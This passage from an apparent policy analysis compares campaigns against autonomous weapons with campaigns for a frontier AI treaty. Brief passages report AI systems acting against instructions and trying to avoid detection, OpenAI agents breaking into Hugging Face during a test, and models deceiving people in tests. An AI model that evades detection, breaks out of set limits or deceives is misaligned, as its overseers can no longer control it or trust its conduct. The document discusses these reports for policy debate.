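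The reasons opponents gave support Rosert and Sauer's argument. Among opponents, 66 per cent said the weapons crossed a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, while 42 per cent worried about technical failures and 24 per cent thought the weapons would be illegal. But the opponents who gave the moral reason made up only about 40 per cent of everyone surveyed.

People can oppose a weapon's use without wanting a treaty against it. In the 2019 European poll, YouGov asked respondents whether their country should work towards an international ban. Support reached 81 per cent in Ireland, 80 per cent in the Netherlands and 72 per cent in Switzerland, according to Swissinfo's *Poll*. The question didn't include any drawback of a ban, such as giving up a weapon that an enemy would keep.

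Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tested what happens when people do hear about such considerations. He built on a 2013 survey of Americans by Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, which found that most opposed the weapons. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that active-duty troops opposed them most strongly. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz asked a version of her question but varied the context. Opposition weakened when the weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. He later said that people's moral qualms also went away if they heard that adversaries were already deploying the weapons, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* in The Colgate Maroon-News, a student paper.

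Carpenter criticised Horowitz's study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). The title refers to the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law that protects people through "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch had cited public revulsion as a reason to ban the weapons, so the dispute mattered legally as well as politically. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he praised Carpenter's survey and accepted that she had shown widespread opposition.

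The two sets of results are compatible because Carpenter and Ipsos measured what people think when they first hear about the weapons, while Horowitz measured how much that opinion changes when people hear the arguments a defence ministry would use. A campaign needs initial support to get governments' attention, and that support has to survive its opponents' arguments for the campaign to win.

The same caution applies to polls on superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This majority combines people who want a pause with people who want a permanent ban. Before relying on this figure, campaigners should ask the same people whether they would still want to wait if China did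 not, or if waiting delayed new medicines.

### Control of an attack and control of a model

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies should not train models unless they could make a strong case that the models would stay under human control (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised his position as supporting "meaningful human control". Because this is Xinhua's paraphrase, it does not show that Altman borrowed the campaign's phrase. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that "people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making".

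The next day, during talks at the White House, President Xi said that China and the United States were both responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had used the same idea in Persuasion to argue for banning superintelligence, which he expects to pursue its own objectives "with no human control". The phrase "human control" suits an AI company, the Chinese government and a group that wants to stop both from building superintelligence, so it is useful for starting a conversation. But agreeing on the phrase does not mean agreeing on a treaty, as with the ten European governments in 2019.

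The phrase also means something different in each debate. A commander keeps control of an attack by limiting the weapon's targets, area and time, and can tighten those limits before the next mission. The weapon may malfunction, but it has no aims of its own. To control a frontier model, a developer has to predict, monitor and correct a system that performs many tasks, including some nobody planned. The system may also work against those efforts, and tighter limits are little help if it can hide that it has broken them. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection.

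Successfully controlling AI can also be dangerous, in a way that has no close parallel in the weapons debate. Altman warned the Council about both losing control to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands. A company with perfect control over a very powerful model would avoid the first danger but might create the second. Campaigners who ask for "human control" of frontier AI therefore need to specify which humans should have that control.

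Docherty's point about weapons does carry over. A rule that developers may train only models they can show to be controllable prohibits all other models. If Miotti is right that superintelligence cannot be controlled, Altman's condition would amount to a ban on it. But this depends on who judges whether a model is controllable. If OpenAI judges its own models, the condition is only a company policy. Altman did call for common international standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, which gives campaigners a basis for requesting an independent judge.

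The moral line transfers more easily to particular uses of AI than to training. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Developing such weapons, like letting a machine decide to kill, is a specific act that most people already condemn. A broader version of the dignity argument would hold that people should decide humanity's future even if an AI system would decide better. Altman came close to this view when he told the Council that there are many things AI "cannot and should not automate", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). This principle would still apply if AI systems became safer. It would not justify a compute threshold by itself, because people could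 train a powerful model and still keep the important decisions for themselves.

The campaign's "digital dehumanisation" framing is a poor fit for a superintelligence treaty. It suits rules on how governments and companies use AI to make decisions about people, and systems much less capable than frontier models can already cause the harm it describes.

### Extinction and the lack of victims

The most distinctive framing in the frontier AI campaigns, used by Miotti among others, is that superintelligence could kill everyone. UN human rights chief Volker Türk has also warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Nova News' *UN rights chief warns AI poses existential threat to humanity*. Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

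This framing has the same weakness that Rosert and Sauer found in the accuracy argument, because it relies on a technical problem that engineers may later solve. Miotti says that research on making AI do what people want lags far behind AI's growing capabilities. If researchers caught up, or a company convincingly claimed that they had, much of the case for a ban would disappear. Governments that want to keep building AI would have a strong incentive to believe the claim.

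It also has no past victims. Landmine campaigners could bring survivors to meetings with diplomats. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had none in 2013, so they relied on imagined cases, such as the children with toy guns and, later, *Slaughterbots*. They could also point to the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers.

Predicting when autonomous weapons would arrive proved risky. Many arms control advocates said they were 20 to 30 years away, while Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". When Russell spoke at the CCW in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. According to a 2021 UN report that Russell cites, Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Campaigners now had a real case to discuss, but the CCW's Review Conference still refused to open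 negotiations in December 2021.

Frontier AI campaigners already face the charge that their warnings are science fiction. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, warned the Security Council that fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* reported that Altman cautioned against both "doomerism" and blind optimism. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the Security Council meeting, compared current AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

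Like advocates of a frontier AI treaty, the campaign against autonomous weapons argued before the harm occurred, but it could expect evidence to accumulate. After the first few deaths, investigators would report what had happened, and states could still act before the weapons spread further. Extinction would leave no one to respond, so AI campaigners have to persuade governments with smaller events that resemble the danger without proving it.

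### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. This gave campaigners much better evidence than a thought experiment, because a leading company had failed to keep its systems within the limits it had set. The UN's scientific panel responded by calling for stronger protections.

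The incident also came up in the Security Council two months later. Altman said the subject "feels different in recent weeks and months". Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". Individual arms executives such as Carr had supported the coalition's principle, but the heads of the leading manufacturers did not ask the Security Council to regulate them.

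The American position did not change. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. The day before, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

The incident also had no single obvious lesson. Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim, wanted mandatory disclosure of what agents had done, but he also argued for more open-source AI, partly because the company had used AI to defend itself. Miotti's proposed ban would stop developers from building the most powerful systems, open or closed. The break-in supports the claim that companies cannot reliably control their agents. It is weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone, and campaigners who present it as proof of that will invite accusations of exaggeration.

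The weapons campaign gives little reason to expect that worse incidents would be enough to secure a treaty. The UN attributed 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. Most drones have a human operator, but the ICRC and other humanitarian organisations used such deaths to explain why rules on autonomy were urgent. The Geneva conference still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Incidents help most when campaigners can connect them to a specific rule that would have prevented them. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, which would at least let campaigners make that connection from a public record instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose.

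## Which coalition and lobbying tactics carry over?

Rosert and Sauer warned in 2021 that Stop Killer Robots had copied the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions too closely. Frontier AI campaigners could repeat the mistake by copying Stop Killer Robots. Some of its methods would still work well for them, especially its public record of every government's position and its small grants to national groups. But the record depends on a single shared demand, which the AI campaigns lack. The AI campaigns also focus more on parliaments than on foreign ministries, and some of the companies they want to restrain say they want limits too.

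### The warning against copying

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compared the autonomous weapons campaign with two that had succeeded. One of them led to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons and involved little public campaigning. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and persuaded governments that deliberately blinding soldiers was inhumane. It did not have to explain the harm, because people already knew what blindness was. The United States at first opposed a ban but became a leading supporter.

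Landmine campaigners had to change people's minds about a weapon that armies considered ordinary and useful. They collected casualty figures from field hospitals, showed photographs of survivors and cited studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value. More than a thousand organisations joined them. When the CCW agreed only weak restrictions, Canada started negotiations outside the UN. In those negotiations, a two-thirds majority could make decisions, and only governments that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights.

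Rosert and Sauer found that Stop Killer Robots recruited allies and educated diplomats much as the earlier campaigns had, and they thought this was useful. They objected to how the campaign described the weapons and where it hoped to get a treaty. Landmines are recognisable and cause recognisable injuries, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Adding it may not change how a drone looks, and a victim's wounds won't show whether the drone that fired had it.

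Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes to the campaign. Campaigners should put human dignity first, as the two had argued in 2019. They should ask for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapons. And they should stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but challenge its practice of consensus, which the convention does not strictly require. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave, because only 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban in 2020 and no influential government was leading the effort.

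This was friendly criticism. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts that co-founded the coalition, and argued in *Stepping back from the brink* that regulating autonomy through the CCW was difficult but feasible.

The coalition had already begun to adopt the second recommendation in 2019, when it proposed a treaty that included a duty to maintain human control. That duty remained in the expert group's text after later cuts, but the text never included a ban on targeting people. Rosert and Sauer were probably right that governments would accept a duty more readily than a prohibition.

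Their advice about the forum is more debatable. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* pointed out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one failed attempt. By that standard the coalition had stayed too long, though the article attributed part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic. The CCW still decided by consensus in November 2026, so the results do not show whether majority voting would have worked. But conditions for leaving are much better than in 2021. Rosert and Sauer put the necessary support at about a third of all states, including influential ones. The coalition now counts about two-thirds of states as supporters, Austria leads the General Assembly resolutions, and France and Germany want a timetable for binding rules.

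Frontier AI shares the features that Rosert and Sauer thought made autonomous weapons hard to stigmatise. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or a harmless one, and campaigners have no victims to show. They should therefore judge each of the coalition's methods by whether it needs photographs or casualty figures.

### A small staff and many members

Stop Killer Robots lists five staff and one communications consultant on its website. Its steering committee includes Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Privacy International, a Nigerian youth organisation and a network of Latin American groups. The coalition had 160 member organisations in 2020 and has more than 300 now. It only recently became a legal entity, by registering as an association in Geneva. Before that, Mines Action Canada, one of its founders, managed its money.

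The coalition depends on its members to lobby their own governments, and it pays for some of that work. In the year to March 2025 it gave them $232,280 in small grants, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The money supported national activities in 26 countries, as well as regional and thematic projects. Since 2018 the grants have reached 59 countries.

With this support, members asked parliamentarians to sign a pledge to press their governments for negotiations. The coalition reported 57 signatories in the year to March 2024 and 132 a year later. The 132 came from 17 countries, an average of fewer than eight per country, which is too few to change a vote in most parliaments. None were from the United States, Russia or Israel. But the grants cost little and gave the coalition contacts in places such as the Gambia and Paraguay that a small Geneva office could not have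 reached alone.

The coalition also sponsors campaigners' travel to UN meetings. In the year to March 2024, its delegations included 21 people from 15 countries, such as Cameroon, Lebanon and Peru, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). A diplomat who might ignore another European expert could hear the case from someone who also lobbies ministers and journalists at home.

A frontier AI campaign could copy this arrangement, but it would have fewer organisations to recruit. Many of the coalition's members had worked on landmines or cluster munitions and knew how to approach a foreign ministry. Campaigners against superintelligence would have to persuade development charities, churches and unions to take up a subject new to most of them. Groups already concerned with surveillance or children's safety online might join sooner, though they would probably want the treaty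 to cover those concerns.

### Keeping score of governments

Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research team, publishes a profile of each government's position on autonomous weapons, covering all 193 UN members, Palestine and the Holy See. The landmine campaign had used a similar method, with lists that praised some governments and shamed others.

Campaigners can use the record to see which governments are undecided, and an official can use it to show a minister that neighbouring countries have already declared their support. A government that tells campaigners one thing and the UN another also risks being caught. The record works because every state can answer the same question, whether it supports negotiating a legally binding instrument. That question doesn't cover what the treaty should contain, so a large number of supporters can hide serious disagreements.

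The coalition used its knowledge of governments to lobby before votes. In 2023 it contacted representatives of 171 states about the first General Assembly resolution, and 164 states voted for it in committee. The coalition credits the result to this campaigning, but such a mild text would probably have passed anyway. Its influence is more plausible in the following year, when it urged governments to send their views to the UN Secretary-General, because a ministry has to work out its position to write a submission, which takes more effort than casting a vote. Of the 58 states that sent their views, the coalition's researchers found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

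The coalition's comments on the expert group's text produced less. Good drafting can help a friendly delegation propose a change, but it can't stop another delegation from objecting.

### Who can keep campaigners out?

Most of these methods require access to officials, and the consensus rule lets one determined state restrict that access. Campaigners had already lost the right to comment on the expert group's report when Russia had them removed from the group's closing talks in May 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots, Russia also interrupted the European Union's delegate until the EU could not speak. The organisers did not broadcast or record the informal talks, so campaigners could not show the public which governments had removed which words.

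Access has also become harder since then. For *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners, including three of the coalition's staff. The campaigners reported stricter visa rules, especially for the United States, and fewer passes to important meetings. According to the guide, funding for humanitarian organisations worldwide also fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which left less money for research and travel.

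The guide's main advice is to spend less effort on diplomats at the UN and more on officials in national capitals, who increasingly make the decisions. Alma Taslidžan of the charity Humanity & Inclusion wanted campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The guide also suggests explaining how a treaty would serve a country's own security, and leaving much of the lobbying to national groups, which officials are more likely to trust.

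Frontier AI campaigners have largely started by lobbying national politicians, as this guide advises disarmament campaigners to do. A foreign government cannot have them removed from a meeting with a British MP or an American senator. But if the United States and China negotiated a treaty between themselves, campaigners might have no access to the talks and would have to influence each government beforehand.

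### The Future of Life Institute's two campaigns

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race". More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it (Sauer 2016, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*). FLI was also mainly responsible for *Slaughterbots*. It worked alongside the coalition without formally joining it.

Scientists were useful allies against autonomous weapons because they understood the technology and most of them did not make weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, was among the first AI experts to support a weapons treaty, according to the coalition's 2024 report. In October 2025 he and Stuart Russell signed an FLI letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

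People well outside science also signed that second letter, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Support from both parties helps in Washington, where a cause backed by only one can stall when the other takes office. But signing a letter commits nobody to a particular treaty, and eleven years after 3,000 researchers signed the 2015 letter, states had still not agreed to negotiate.

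Russell learned from the weapons campaign to appeal to governments' self-interest, and advocates of a superintelligence treaty now do the same. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wanted Britain to lead the push for an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argued that an arms race would endanger the countries that lead it, because they could lose control of their own military systems. This argument is probably stronger for superintelligence than for autonomous weapons, since an army can usually switch off or recall a drone that malfunctions.

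The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has far more money than the coalition has ever given its members. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Financial Statements*. It spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications alone, about 25 times what the coalition gave in small grants in the year to March 2025. The comparison is rough, because FLI works on much more than treaties and the coalition spends money on more than grants.

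But one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, provided $45.2 million, or 99 per cent of FLI's revenue. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. This dependence makes FLI vulnerable if the money stops, and opponents can dismiss its campaigns as one donor's project. The coalition has a milder version of this problem. Most of its funding in the year to March 2025 came through a single Swiss foundation, and it wanted to find more donors. But its 300 member organisations make it harder to dismiss.

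FLI could gain some of that breadth by funding a grants programme as large as the coalition's, which would cost about half of one per cent of what FLI spent in 2025. The grants could support people in countries that have a vote at the UN but no campaign on frontier AI, provided they were free to disagree with FLI about what to ask for.

### Bills in London and Washington

ControlAI has concentrated on legislators. It drafted a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is more than half the number of parliamentarians in 17 countries who had signed the coalition's pledge by March 2025. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

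In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. Eight days later, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI had separately shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties.

The British and American bills both ban superintelligence and call for an international agreement, but define their terms differently. The table draws on Roll Call and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

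| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or evade human authorities | AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, or that could destroy humanity |
| What "precursor" means | Resources or inputs that could help to build superintelligence | Abilities such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people or modifying its own functions |
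| How the bill treats precursors | The government would monitor and restrict them | Systems that show them would be illegal |
| International action | Britain would work for a worldwide ban | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would pursue agreements with the State Department |

Frontier models have already deceived people in tests, so a department that took the American list of precursors literally might have to ban models already in use. The British bill avoids this by restricting what goes into a model, but its definition of superintelligence would require an official to decide whether a system could defeat the state without testing this directly.

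The sponsors share an aim, but a treaty would have to reconcile their definitions. The British definition refers only to British security, so each country that copied it would ban something slightly different. Campaigners could make negotiators' work easier by agreeing on common wording before more legislatures take up the idea.

The American bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs. He acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement.

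Legislators hesitate to restrict domestic companies before there is a treaty, while other governments may doubt a country that proposes a treaty but leaves its own companies alone. A law could address both concerns by taking effect only when other countries adopt similar limits, though it would be weaker than what Sanders and Casar propose.

Neither bill is likely to pass. Private members' bills rarely become law in Britain, and Sobel's was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill six weeks before the midterm elections. Whatever the election results, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors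 would then have to reintroduce it.

Asking for less might not win over the British government. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Lord Clement-Jones had proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would create a power to shut down a runaway AI system as a last resort. This was much milder than a ban on superintelligence, and the government rejected it too.

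### Parliaments or foreign ministries?

Campaigners for a frontier AI treaty could sensibly start with parliaments. A law in a country that hosts frontier developers could do more than dozens of votes at the United Nations. The United States matters most, and it normally needs the support of two-thirds of its senators to ratify a treaty. Senators who are persuaded to support a domestic bill may later vote for ratification too. The two-thirds requirement is a good reason to work with both parties, as ControlAI says it does.

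But legislators cannot open international negotiations. Sobel's bill would require Britain to seek a worldwide ban, and without it ministers can decline to do so. Frontier AI campaigners need a government, not necessarily Britain's or the United States', to take up their cause as Austria did for the coalition.

Campaigners for a frontier AI treaty could use their contacts in parliaments to find a supportive government. A legislator in a smaller country can ask the foreign minister, on the record, whether the government would support negotiations on binding limits for frontier AI. Even a cautious answer would give campaigners the first entry in a public record of governments' positions, like the autonomous weapons coalition's.

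### Can the AI campaigns agree on one question?

Such a record would be difficult to compile today, because the campaigns ask governments for different things. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, rejected calls to "pace" AI development, arguing that slowing down would do nothing to remove the danger. Sanders wants a ban and a pause. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wants an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but preferred "a more measured approach".

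The autonomous weapons coalition could compromise more easily than campaigners who think superintelligence would kill everyone. A treaty that banned only some autonomous weapons would still save the people those weapons would have killed, whereas those campaigners would have little reason to celebrate a treaty that delayed superintelligence by two years.

Even without a shared treaty text, the campaigns could all ask every government whether it supports opening negotiations on binding limits, and record separately whether it favours a ban, red lines or inspections. ControlAI might worry that negotiations would end in a weak agreement, and what happened to the expert group's text shows that this worry is reasonable. But publishing the separate answers would at least make it harder for a government that only wanted inspections to pass for a supporter of a ban.

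### Developers who ask for limits

The coalition's main opponents were governments that wanted to keep the weapons. Frontier AI campaigners face similar resistance from the Trump administration, but some of the people who build the technology are also warning about it. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, has put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026 with a similar warning. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for the industry to pace its development.

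Such statements help lobbyists because legislators cannot easily dismiss them as outsiders' fears. Sanders argued that it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products if their own leaders admit they are losing control. The Labour MP Darren Jones went further and said governments must step in whether or not the warnings are genuine. Lobbyists can use his argument to answer people who suspect the companies of exaggerating to advertise their products.

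But the support has limits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Every developer can say the same and continue building frontier AI. Casar also objected to relying on voluntary commitments that each company bases on its own tolerance for risk, which he said no other industry is allowed to do. A company might prefer a voluntary slowdown because it would make binding rules seem less urgent.

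The industry's support doesn't determine what governments will do, either. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", and that he intended to stay ahead of China. His vice-president, J. D. Vance, has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Campaigners can use Vance's remark in meetings with Republicans, but Trump still sets the policy.

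Campaigners could adapt the coalition's record of governments' positions to find out how far the companies' support goes. They could ask each developer whether it would accept a specific binding limit, such as compulsory inspection of its largest training runs, and whether it would do so before its competitors did. If they published the answers and updated them every year, legislators could see which of the companies that express concern actually want a law.

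## Would a treaty without the leading powers work?

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the United States and Russia. Willing states did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Members of those treaties destroyed nearly all their stocks, but several countries outside them kept making the weapons and used them when they went to war. The same method could produce some useful rules for frontier AI. It would work poorly for a ban on superintelligence, because a single country outside the treaty with enough computing power could defeat the ban.

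### How willing states went ahead

The CCW had failed to agree on strong rules for landmines or cluster munitions, so Canada invited other governments to negotiate a landmine treaty elsewhere, and Norway did the same for cluster munitions. The landmine treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and 122 countries signed it on 3 December 1997.

In Just Security (2023), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch recommended the Oslo Process, the talks that banned cluster munitions, as a model for talks on autonomous weapons. Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, many of which fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. Any state could join the talks if it committed at the start to a ban. Participants gave themselves less than two years and let survivors and campaigners take part. The rules also allowed voting. Nobody called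 a vote, but a government that knew it could lose one had little reason to hold out. The talks ended in Dublin on 30 May 2008, when the conference adopted the treaty.

The commitment at the start probably mattered most, because it stopped opponents of a ban from joining the talks to weaken it. It also kept away the countries with some of the largest arsenals. The United States, Russia, China and India belong to neither treaty.

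Campaigners expected the treaties to influence those countries anyway, through stigma. Once most governments have outlawed a weapon, a country that uses it can expect condemnation, its allies may refuse to supply or transport the weapon, and manufacturers lose customers. A government may then decide that the weapon isn't worth using, even if it never signs the treaty. Docherty's example was the United States, which by 2023 had used cluster munitions only once in twenty years, in an attack in Yemen.

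### What changed inside and outside the treaties

The table draws mainly on Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster Munitions* (2026). The number of cluster munitions destroyed comes from Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026).

| | Landmine treaty | Cluster munition treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112, plus 12 that have signed but not ratified |
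| Weapons destroyed by members | More than 55 million | 1.49 million |
| Recent use by members | Ukraine, with unconfirmed reports from the Thai–Cambodian border | None confirmed since 2008 |
| Recent use by non-members | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Non-members that make the weapons or keep the option | 15 | 18 |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other leftover explosives | 1,063 |
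| Withdrawals | 5 | 1 |

The landmine treaty's members have a good record, with all but five reporting that they have no stockpile. Destroying the mines also makes the decision harder to reverse, because a government that changes its mind must first find a supplier or build a factory.

The evidence about non-members is weaker. The United States did not join the landmine treaty, but WGCU noted that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. Campaigners can't credit the treaty with all of this, since the American moratorium on exporting mines dates from 1992, five years before the treaty. The restraint was also reversible. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, although its own policy of June 2022 ruled out such transfers. Common Dreams' *Global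 Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on using mines.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Docherty wrote in May 2023 that NATO countries had refused Ukraine's request for them. Two months later the United States agreed to supply them, and by September 2026 Türkiye had also disclosed plans to do so. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. It has since signed a three-year production contract with the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

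A state's vote at the UN is an even less reliable guide to its conduct. In 2024 the General Assembly passed its annual resolution on the landmine treaty by 173 votes to 1, with 14 abstentions. Myanmar has voted for that resolution every year since 2022, while its army has laid more mines. Myanmar recorded 1,891 casualties in 2025, the most of any country.

Stigma seems to deter non-members from using a weapon when they have no pressing need for it, but not in a major war. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties in 2025. These casualties do not show that the treaties failed, since nobody knows how many people would have died if the members had kept 55 million mines. But most members have not fought a war in which they would have wanted the weapons, which partly explains their good record.

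### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan on 1 April. He said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing threat.

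The Mine Ban Treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war by then. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. No country had left before. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, wrote that more countries had left it than any other humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had also left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

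The five countries may not have needed the mines. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces assessed the treaty and advised against leaving. Their commander said more efficient modern weapons could do the same job, and mines worked poorly against heavily armed units. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that his country could defend itself without withdrawing. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. Ministers in Estonia and Latvia overrode this advice within about a year, which suggests that they were reacting more to the general threat from Russia than to a specific military need.

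Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed under the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty because it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced a suspension. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, since Ukraine had joined relying on Russian, American and British promises not to attack it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replied that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and does not allow suspensions. The campaign's legal argument is strong, but Ukraine has gone on making and using mines, including some that drones drop.

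At least 22 other members expressed deep concern about the five withdrawals, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines described the overall public reaction as "relatively muted". Stigma depends on governments being willing to criticise their friends, and few wanted to criticise countries that feared a Russian attack.

A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out Russia would put its neighbours in this position from the first day. They would be giving up a weapon that Russia could keep and that may be more useful to them than mines. Some would probably refuse to join, and others might leave when the threat grew. Negotiators could make leaving harder by requiring a longer notice period, but this would also put off governments that were already hesitating.

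However, a weapons treaty can lose several members and still protect people in the countries that remain. The landmine treaty still covers more than four-fifths of the world's countries, and Lebanon joined it during a conflict.

### The case against an autonomous weapons treaty

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, Le Poidevin reported. They see no need for a new treaty because armies must already spare civilians, whatever weapon they use. India has called a binding treaty premature.

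Supporters answer that if no person chose the target, it may be hard to say who broke the law. The record of cluster munitions also supports a specific ban, since 87 per cent of the people they killed or injured in 2025 were civilians. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia has long maintained that the weapons are lawful and that the harm comes from improper use. Under general rules, each army judges its own use of a weapon, and a specific ban takes that judgement away where armies keep getting it wrong.

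The United States and Israel have also argued that more precise weapons would spare civilians. Russell replies that cheap weapons would mean more attacks. The two-tier approach also addresses the argument, because it would leave precise weapons legal if they operate under human control and attack military equipment. The argument therefore counts mainly against the proposed ban on targeting people, but a weapon that targets people must recognise surrender or injury as well as hit its target.

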